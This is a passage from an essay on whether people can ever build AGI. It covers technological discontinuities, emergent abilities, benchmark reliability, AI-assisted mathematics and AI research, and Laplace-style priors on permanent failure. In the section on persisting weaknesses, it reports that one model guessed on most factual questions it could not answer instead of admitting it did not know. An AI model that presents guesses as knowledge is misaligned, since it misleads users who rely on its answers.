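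Christiano's reply weakens the argument considerably, though it doesn't rule out a threshold. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adds that evolution couldn't have assembled intelligence from many parts that were useless until the last one was in place. There must have been a gradual path to human intelligence, but engineers may not be following it.

The comparison may also attribute to individual brains what people achieved together. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantities and causes, but they were much better at learning from others and at other social tasks. Two-year-olds are still developing, so adult brains may have other advantages. But the results suggest that people owe much of their success to knowledge they learn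 from earlier generations.

Small differences in how well people pass on knowledge can have large effects. The society that forgets 5% of its knowledge each year stops accumulating it at 200 units. If it forgot only 0.5%, it would reach 2,000 units, even though its members were no more inventive and it crossed no threshold.

If culture explains most of the gap, language models start with a great advantage, because they train on a large part of what people have written down. Deutsch would object that culture itself depends on a jump. He argues that nobody can copy complex behaviour, such as making a fire, without guessing what each step is for, and that making such guesses already means creating explanations. Yet he also says that our ancestors had this ability for hundreds of thousands of years while their technology hardly changed. He blames cultures that trained children never to deviate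 from tradition. That is speculative, but early humans did make similar stone hand axes for more than a million years. If he is right, the jump had almost no visible effect for longer than our species has existed.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Apes and humans are a single case, and technology offers many more. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress came. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, so the jump was 95 years.

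Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump worth more than 10 years of progress, and 15 had one worth more than 100. Many of these trends were too irregular to predict with confidence. AI Impacts judged that only ten events were both worth more than a century of progress and clearly out of line with the earlier trend. They include the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons, which produced about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. The researchers chose the trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

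Some of the ten came from steady progress that passed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how this happened with transatlantic travel. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record for an ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as liners, so years of gradual improvement in speed showed up all at once in the record for crossing the Atlantic.

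Nuclear weapons had a different kind of threshold. An atomic bomb with too little uranium doesn't explode at all, whereas a slightly worse aeroplane could still fly. Nobody could have invented the bomb by repeatedly modifying dynamite and keeping the changes that made bigger explosions. Physicists succeeded because their theory predicted a chain reaction before anyone had produced one. If AGI has a threshold like this, humanity is far more likely to fail to build it, especially if humans are incapable of finding the theory.

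The history of technology gives some reason to think AI won't require a sudden jump. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the strength of chess programs, nor when a neural network won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 had 0.7. General intelligence is more like overall performance than a single feature. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that jumps are less likely when many people are working hard on a problem, because somebody will usually find a slightly worse version first.

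But AI Impacts measured how far a technology moved along an existing scale, and a change in kind may not show up on such a scale. A graph of calculations per second wouldn't show which machine was the first that could run any program. AI Impacts' collection also can't include jumps that nobody has managed to make.

### How smooth gains can look like jumps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and one mistake ruins the result. If a machine gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^20.

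| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A machine whose success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90% will still usually fail a task that requires 20 correct steps in a row. If the rate then rises to 99%, the machine will usually succeed. People who saw only the finished work might think it had suddenly acquired a new ability.

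This arithmetic is central to a dispute about language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in small models but appeared in larger ones. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their general definition of emergence: "when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they had about 13 billion weights, when scores rose sharply.

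In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps might come from how the tests were scored. The arithmetic test was all-or-nothing, like the 20-step task, and gave credit only if every digit was right. When they instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, improvement was smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the probability a model gives to the right words often changes smoothly while its accuracy jumps.

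Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a study by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, who compared models by their prediction error in training rather than their size. On certain tasks, performance began to improve only once this error fell below a certain level, even when scored with continuous measures. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another explanation, that larger models become predictably better at learning from examples in a prompt and at following instructions, which helps them with many tasks at once. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models too, so such changes don't require enormous scale.

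Gradual changes inside a network can produce a sudden jump in its performance. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. It soon got every training example right by memorizing them, but failed on sums it hadn't seen. Much later in training, it abruptly began to get those right as well. The researchers found that the wave-based method it used for new sums had been developing gradually long before its scores on them improved.

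Schaeffer's point is mainly about prediction, and usefulness can still jump even if the underlying improvement is smooth. For example, an accounting program that gets nearly every digit right is not useful. This supports the argument from continued progress, because small gains can carry a machine past a threshold without anyone having a special insight. But researchers can study only the thresholds that models have already crossed. If every model still lacks an ability, its score stays at zero whether the machinery behind it is slowly forming or not forming at all. To tell the difference, researchers need something like Nanda's internal measurements, which require knowing what to look for.

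### Whether machines have already crossed the line

Progress over the past two years looks smooth or abrupt depending on the measure. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 reports a new record of 174 by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose much more suddenly. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, it was 97.6%.

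These results are compatible, because the index treats each test's score as an S-shaped function of a model's overall capability C:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here D is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. If capability, C, rises in equal steps, the score might go from 5% to 27%, then 73%, then 95%. Scores on a single test can therefore jump while capability rises steadily. But the formula also assumes that a single number can describe each model's capability. It can show that this number is rising quickly, but not whether raising it further would lead to AGI.

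Some weaknesses have persisted. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know. That would be a serious fault in a colleague, but it doesn't look like a fundamental barrier, since the firm had measured a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon a month earlier. A more serious gap is that most models still don't become more skilled through practice on the job. If AGI includes the ability to learn new kinds of work, skill at existing work can't make up for this.

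Some researchers think AGI has already arrived. In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and say that any exact cutoff is arbitrary. They think we should judge whether machines are intelligent the way we judge other people, from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They point out that people also misremember things with confidence. They also think slow learning doesn't count against a machine, because someone who takes ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who takes one.

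Philosophers and other readers of Daily Nous raised several objections. Tim Maudlin replied that a large enough table of prepared answers could imitate any conversation without being intelligent, so how a machine produces its answers matters as well as the answers themselves. This objection is fair if the question is whether the machine really thinks, but it matters less if AGI is a question of what work a machine can do. Even a table limited to 100-character questions would be impossibly large, so no real machine can be working that way.

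Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do but call that standard biased towards humans when critics mention tasks that involve controlling a body. Will Conner objected that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't do this, but say an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent.

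The chess example seems the least convincing part of the argument. It shows that a slow learner can end up just as skilled as a fast learner, but a person who stopped learning at graduation would soon struggle in most professions. On the evidence so far, machines have the breadth that people once thought only AGI would have, but they don't yet have the human ability to keep learning. Whether they count as AGI depends mostly on whether the definition includes that ability.

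### How far to trust the tests

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that nobody can model the complex systems behind human intelligence, also think the test scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests the models had seen those solutions in training. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs.

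Memorized solutions raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct programs lower it. If the 82 problems (59.4% of 138) were impossible to pass honestly, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84% on the full set of 500. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer set that includes private code, leading models scored only about 23% at first. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this is partly because the newer problems are longer and harder.

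Landgrebe and Smith also criticize Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result, which can raise a score by luck alone. If ten equally good versions each get a score with a random error whose standard deviation is about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

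Their criticisms are good reasons to distrust small differences between models, but they admit that a flawed test doesn't show that the ability is missing. Memorization also can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Majumdar raises a more general difficulty by proving that arbitrarily small changes in the set of tasks can make a machine no longer count as AGI. How worrying this is depends on what counts as a small change. If performance on each task ranges from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can't change the average by more than 0.01, so only a machine within 0.01 of the cutoff could lose its status. But if somebody slightly rewords every task, a machine that relies on the wording might fail at all of them. Only experiments can show how often that happens. Majumdar also proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is AGI. People can still test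 a particular machine, but they shouldn't expect a test to settle the matter beyond dispute.

A capability threshold could stop progress permanently if, as with the atomic bomb, there were no partial successes to guide the search, and if humans also couldn't work out a theory to guide it instead. Laboratories might then improve their models for centuries without producing the missing ability. But a threshold could also be easy to cross and hard to notice. The first AGI might look like another model with a slightly higher score until someone gave it an unfamiliar job for a year and found that it had learned the work.

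## Whether machines could find what people cannot

The limits of human minds would keep people from building AGI only if people had to find the design on their own. AI systems now take part in research, and in 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If they can do AI research too, they might find a design for AGI that people would never have found.

### A goal short of AGI

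The idea goes back to a 1965 article by Good, quoted in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

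This is no help to someone who doubts that people can build AGI, because it starts with a machine well beyond AGI. But the argument can start with much less:

1. People can build a system that, working with them, does better AI research than people can do alone.
2. That system, or a successor it helps to design, can find a design for AGI that people couldn't have found.
3. People can tell that the design works and can use it.

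Therefore, people can build AGI even if they could never have worked out how to do it themselves.

The first premise may not set an easier goal than AGI. AI research includes reading papers, writing programs, planning experiments that take weeks, and deciding which of a hundred ideas deserves a month of a data centre's time. A machine that could do all of this as well as the best researchers might already be close to AGI. The goal is in one respect harder than AGI, because a machine with ordinary human abilities would count as AGI, but a system that finds what people can't has to be better than people at some part of the search.

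People can keep doing the parts they are good at, which makes the goal easier. Machines have outdone people at particular tasks since the first calculators, so a team of people and machines may find things that neither would find alone, long before any machine is generally intelligent. Tools have always extended human minds, though earlier ones mostly supplied memory and arithmetic rather than ideas.

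Someone who believes in cognitive closure could reply that people may also be unable to work out how to design the research system. A chimpanzee can't build a radio or a machine that would invent one. One way to test this reply is to check whether the systems people have already built have found things that people hadn't.

### Algorithms and theorems

Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method students learn takes n^3 multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a faster method, which takes about n^2.81. Over the following decades researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37.

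In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by AI, that brings the exponent as close to 2.25 as anyone likes. In November its AI proved that no algorithm can go below 2.25, as Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes. For very large tables, doubling n multiplies the work by

2^3 = 8

with the school method, by about 7 with Strassen's, and by

2^2.25 ≈ 4.8

with the best possible one.

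The algorithm was part of a much larger release. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) counts 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, but adds that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, and that none of the results brings us closer to resolving P versus NP. That failure rate matters little in mathematics if a computer can recognize the successes, but it would matter more in AI research, where it can take an expensive experiment to find out that an idea has failed.

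AI search has already improved the training of AI, though the published gains are small. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It sped up one component used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened their training by 1%.

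### What people contributed to two proofs

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took months of expert guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* article that contrasts OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's long collaboration with Claude. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told the magazine that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, so it also relied heavily on earlier human work.

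Nobody has yet understood the whole proof. Alpöge released it only as Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities established that the code proves the Riemann Hypothesis, which they could do without knowing why the argument works. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas and explain them in their own terms.

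The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had a quicker and more reassuring history. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed it while studying when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. They considered formulas that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if the number varies substantially from one string to another, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it, and that the size of this influence depends on the formula's degree, not on the number of bits. If so, an ordinary computer could imitate a quantum one on most inputs by reading the most influential bit, working out which bit is now the most influential, and repeating until the answer is nearly settled.

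The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with its own research system running an unreleased Anthropic model, according to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). David Turturean of PSI built the system. It produced a complete proof on the third day of its run and then improved the result twice, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026). AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the draft paper and the formal proof, while Turturean reviewed the paper and took responsibility for it.

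In this case, human experts did come to understand the proof. PSI gave it to four researchers who had already solved a special case. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), they rebuilt the argument around four main steps with help from Anthropic's public models. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years.

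Neither proof therefore shows that a machine has found something people cannot find. Both do support the first premise in mathematics, since people with AI settled questions that people alone had not. They also support the third premise, because the Lean community could confirm the Riemann proof without understanding it. People could likewise run a program that nobody understood and see whether it did the work.

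### Faster research at Anthropic

Improving AI is a different task from doing mathematics, and the most detailed evidence on it comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

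METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not extend to messier work.

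Anthropic's statements about how much AI speeds up its research changed between August and November. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document the company called it plausible that it had passed that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the figures in it. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November it said that it had met it. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

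Doubling the speed of progress may require a much larger increase in the work researchers get done. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computation for training, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If labour and computation matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, since

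2^2 = 4 and 3^2 = 9

Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

A reply by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less of the credit. It uses a formula in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computation^0.45

and points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to buy them more computation. If both double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase (on a logarithmic scale). Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI. Tadepalli likewise concludes that the true share is less than half.

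Even the lower figure would mean AI is noticeably speeding up the search. It wouldn't show that AI has found an approach its developers couldn't have, since Anthropic might have made the same improvements later without AI's help.

### Choosing what to work on

In the cases above, people had already chosen the problem, and a correct answer was easy to recognize. People could also recognize AGI once it was built, by giving it unfamiliar work and watching it learn. But before then, researchers have to choose among ideas that may take years to produce results, and they have no way to check whether a research direction is worth pursuing as a computer can check a proof.

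*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such choices by comparing their preferences with experts' judgements on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Wang repeated the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

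Someone tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would typically score within about five percentage points of 50%, so even a score of 60% is only modest evidence of judgement. The models in the rerun were better than their predecessors at most other things, so research judgement doesn't seem to improve automatically with other abilities.

The test measures whether models agree with experts, not whether the proposals worked. A model that noticed something experts had missed would sometimes disagree with them too, and would score lower even if it was right. Scores near chance probably don't reflect superior insight, but a better test would have models predict the results of experiments that haven't been run yet.

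An AI with poor judgement couldn't run the whole search by itself, but it could still assist the team in the first premise, where people go on choosing the directions. If people keep choosing the wrong directions, though, faster assistants won't solve the problem. A discussion of a model of research by Thomas Kwa raises this possibility for commercial software, where developers may test product ideas more quickly and cheaply but find good ones about as often as before.

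### Inherited blind spots

Language models learn from what people have written, so they may also learn whatever assumptions have kept people from working out how to build AGI. For example, if every textbook contains the same mistake, a model trained on textbooks will probably learn it.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is a good test of this worry because experts had a strong opinion about it. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was exactly 2. A system that reproduced their view might have kept looking for faster algorithms forever, but OpenAI's AI proved that those algorithms don't exist.

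AI has also used methods that experts find strange. Dana Moshkovitz worked for years towards a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first reaction to OpenAI's proof, in which she called one of its central constructions "alien craziness" but suspected that a more natural proof exists.

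Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) gives an older example, from the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning from a large collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became far better than any person after playing against itself for three days.

In Go and Lean, though, the machine's work faced a strict test that did not depend on its inherited assumptions. A Go move that contradicts centuries of advice can still win the game, and Lean accepts any valid proof, however bizarre. If people grade a model's research ideas by how promising they look, training will reward the model for sharing the graders' assumptions. AI systems that do research are therefore most likely to escape human blind spots where their ideas are graded by experiment.

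### Reaching the same peak sooner

Faster research on the current approach might only mean reaching its limits sooner. If developers worked twice as fast on the machine whose yearly gains keep halving, its score would reach 70 after one year instead of two, but it would still never pass 80. METR's estimate can't rule this out, because it is based on an index of existing tests.

Automated research could, however, help a field leave a local peak by making large changes faster to try. A machine with 100 parts has 3.9 million possible four-part changes. A team that tested ten a day would need more than a thousand years to try them all, while an automated system that tested 100,000 a day would need 39 days. This works only if each test takes little computation. Some ideas about AI can be tested in small models, but others may need a large training run, and then computation limits the search however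 many ideas the machines produce.

A field also escapes local peaks more easily if its members start in different places, but copies of one model may all prefer the same ideas. Even rival companies can converge. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which concerns the difficulty of algebraic problems. The proofs establish different bounds, so they aren't the same argument, but both companies had aimed their systems at the same famous problem. A laboratory that wanted variety would have to encourage it deliberately, for example by rewarding some of its AI researchers for novelty, as Lehman and Stanley did with their robots.

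### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

Thorstad argues that self-improvement would run into diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first catches are easy, but the remaining fish are warier and live deeper down. In the 1950s, for instance, every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. He also cites falling research productivity in the chip industry. Replacing human researchers with machines won't prevent this, he says, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

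Jones's model of knowledge, in which β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, shows what follows if Thorstad is right. Let A be knowledge as a multiple of today's level and g its growth rate today. Suppose that, as AI improves, the amount of research grows in proportion to A^λ. Then

growth rate of A = g × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth gets faster and faster, as Good expected. If the two are equal, knowledge grows at a steady rate. If λ is smaller, as Thorstad thinks likely in the long run, growth slows down and

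A(t) = (1 + (β − λ)gt)^(1/(β − λ))

Under this formula, knowledge can grow without limit. With g at 1%, β at 3 and λ at 1, it reaches 4.6 times its present level after a thousand years, compared with 3.1 times without help from machines. Self-improvement can therefore take research further than people would have, even if it doesn't produce an explosion. A shrinking human population would no longer cap knowledge either, because machines can do the research.

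Thorstad's second objection is that bottlenecks limit how much research can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Building chip factories and power stations takes time, however clever the designs are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too. Such bottlenecks would limit the speed of research, but slow research may still produce artificial general intelligence.

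Thorstad also lists physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat chips give off. These could keep machines from getting far above the human level, but they are less likely to prevent AGI, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

He argues against the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objections are therefore much stronger against Good's intelligence explosion than against using AI to find one missing idea. They would apply fully to that use only if AGI were very far beyond what people already know.

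### Whether a machine can study the mind

Van Rooij and Guest deny that AI can automate cognitive science, the study of how minds work. If they are right, machines may not supply the theory of intelligence that people lack. *How Hard is Cognitive Science?* (2021), by Rich, van Rooij and colleagues, supports this view with a proof that inferring a theory of what produced observed behaviour is intractable, and that some versions of the problem are impossible for any algorithm to solve.

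Like the Ingenia theorem, this result concerns the hardest cases, and the behaviour of real minds may be much easier to explain. The result also applies to people, because Rich and colleagues meant it as a model of what human scientists do. If it showed that machines can't do cognitive science, it would show that psychologists can't either, yet psychologists have found useful theories of colour vision and memory.

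Van Rooij and Guest are more convincing when they argue that prediction isn't explanation. The Riemann proof shows that a machine can settle a question and leave people almost as puzzled as before, and AI research on the mind could do the same. That would disappoint psychologists, but engineers could still build a working system from a 250,000-page design that nobody understood.

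## How likely permanent failure is, and what follows for risk

Researchers founded the field of AI at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 and have been trying to build a generally intelligent machine ever since. Seventy years later, they still don't agree that anyone has built one. How much this should lower an optimist's confidence depends on how hard the task looked at the start and how one interprets the progress since.

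### Counting failed years

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that there is some fixed chance of a sunrise each day, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before anyone has seen a sunrise. His rule of succession follows from these assumptions. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

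(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Three sunrises in a row, for example, give a probability of 4/5 for a fourth.

If each year since 1956 counts as a trial, AI has had 70 trials and no successes. The chance of AGI in the next year is then 1/72, and the chance that the next m years all fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × (70 + m)/(71 + m) = 71/(71 + m)

The chance of failing for another 70 years is about 50%, and for another thousand years it is about 7%. It falls towards zero as m grows, so the rule gives zero probability to AGI never arriving. This follows from Laplace's starting assumption, because if the yearly chance of success is above zero, however slightly, people who keep trying forever will eventually succeed.

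Anyone who thinks people may be unable to find AGI has to include that possibility from the beginning. Suppose they give it 10%, and spread the other 90% evenly over all possible yearly chances, as Laplace did. If people can't find AGI, 70 failures in a row are certain. If they can, the probability of 70 failures is 1/71. The probability that people can't find it is now

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/71) ≈ 0.89

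The probability assigned to people being unable to build AGI has risen from 10% to 89%, although the only reason anyone has offered for thinking they can't is that they haven't done it yet.

This result is misleading for two reasons. First, the calculation uses only whether AGI arrived each year, so the year in which researchers invented the transformer counts the same as a year in which they did nothing. Second, it initially assumes that every yearly chance of success from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Seventy years of failure lower the estimate so much only because this initial assumption was far too optimistic.

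### A less hopeful starting point

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps Laplace's method but changes where it starts. He asks what it would be reasonable to believe for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI hadn't arrived. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then in the simplest version of his model the chance in the next year, after n failures, is

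1/(N + n)

To choose N, Davidson compares AGI with other ambitious goals. He lists 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. A notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. It is much rarer for an invention to transform work and society as much as AGI might. He considers all these comparisons weak and settles on a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. That implies a 50% chance of success within about 300 years.

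The choice makes an enormous difference to someone who starts with a 10% doubt that people can find AGI at all.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | The 10% doubt after 70 failed years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 89% |
| 1/10 | 49% |
| 1/100 | 16% |
| 1/300 | 12% |
| 1/1000 | 11% |

Davidson did a similar calculation, starting with a 20% probability that AGI would never be built. By 2020 this probability had risen to only 23% if the chance of success in the first year of research was 1/300, but to 67% if it was 1/10. He found the second result implausible and took it as a reason to reject such high first-year chances. People who expected AGI to take centuries have learned very little from its absence so far.

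His model also implies a substantial chance that AGI arrives extremely late. With a first-year chance of 1/300, and even assigning no probability to AGI never arriving, there is a 27% chance (369/1,369) of a further thousand years without it, which for most practical purposes is the same as never.

Years may also be the wrong thing to count, since far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% if he counts years, 8% if he counts growth in research effort, and 15% if he counts growth in computation. Combining these, and assigning a 10% chance to AGI being impossible, he arrives at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of his framework, objects that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" of AGI or to give it a probability. Davidson's reply to this kind of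 objection is that his results depend on how hard he judges the task to be, not on whether research literally consists of trials. That seems right, but it means the formula's results mostly reflect his initial judgement of the difficulty.

### What partial advances add

Davidson meant his figures as a starting point and deliberately left out what AI could do. In 2021 he thought the shortcomings of existing systems were a reason to lower the figures for the next few years, but the achievements of 2026 are a reason to raise them.

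Such achievements make permanent failure less likely, as a simple model shows. Suppose the way to AGI has ten stages, and AI has passed seven. If there is an impassable barrier, equally likely to be at any stage, the chance that AI would have got this far is 3/10. Assume that AI was certain to get this far by now if there is no barrier. The odds in favour of a barrier should then fall to 3/10 of what they were. The 12% in the table becomes about 4%, and Laplace's 89% becomes 70%.

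The weak assumption is that the barrier could be anywhere. Sceptics usually expect it near the end, such as at the ability to create explanations or to learn on the job. If there is an 80% chance that it lies in the last three stages, the 12% falls only to 10%. And if AI progress is like a monkey climbing ever taller trees to reach the moon, AI hasn't passed any stages. Solving a problem is therefore evidence against permanent failure only to the extent that people would have expected a barrier to stop AI from solving it. Sceptics who keep moving the barrier to whatever AI can't do yet should still become less confident each time, because they had thought it might be at the stage AI just passed.

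With Davidson's central value and a starting doubt of 10% or 20%, these assumptions give a probability of permanent failure of about 4% to 20%. Someone with a strong argument for a barrier could reasonably choose a higher probability, but none of the arguments from closed minds or intractable searches is strong enough to make permanent failure the most likely outcome. If AGI has already arrived, as Chen and colleagues believe, the probability is zero.

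### Newcomb and the flying machine

All this depends on judging what people will be able to do, and even excellent scientists have done that badly. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb warned against reasoning that people can achieve anything because they have achieved many wonders. He called this unsound when "applied to a wonder long sought and never found." He expected a watchmaker to build the first successful flying machine, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

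He returned to the subject in an article that Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* dates to 22 October 1903, asking whether engineers might have to admit that flight was one of the problems "with which man can never cope", like squaring the circle. The article, reprinted in Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), discusses an existence proof much like the one from the brain, that birds can fly, so surely people can find out how. Newcomb answered that a bird has its own muscles and nerves, while a flying machine must rely on clumsy engines and carry a man who weighs more than any flying bird. He also suspected that human minds might be unable to understand gravity well enough to overcome it. He thought a being who did understand such things might be no better able to explain them to us than we are to explain a ship's engines to a fish.

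His best argument was about size. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases 2^3 = 8 times but its wing area only 2^2 = 4 times. Each square metre of wing then has to support twice as much weight, so a model that flies may be useless as a guide to a machine that carries a person.

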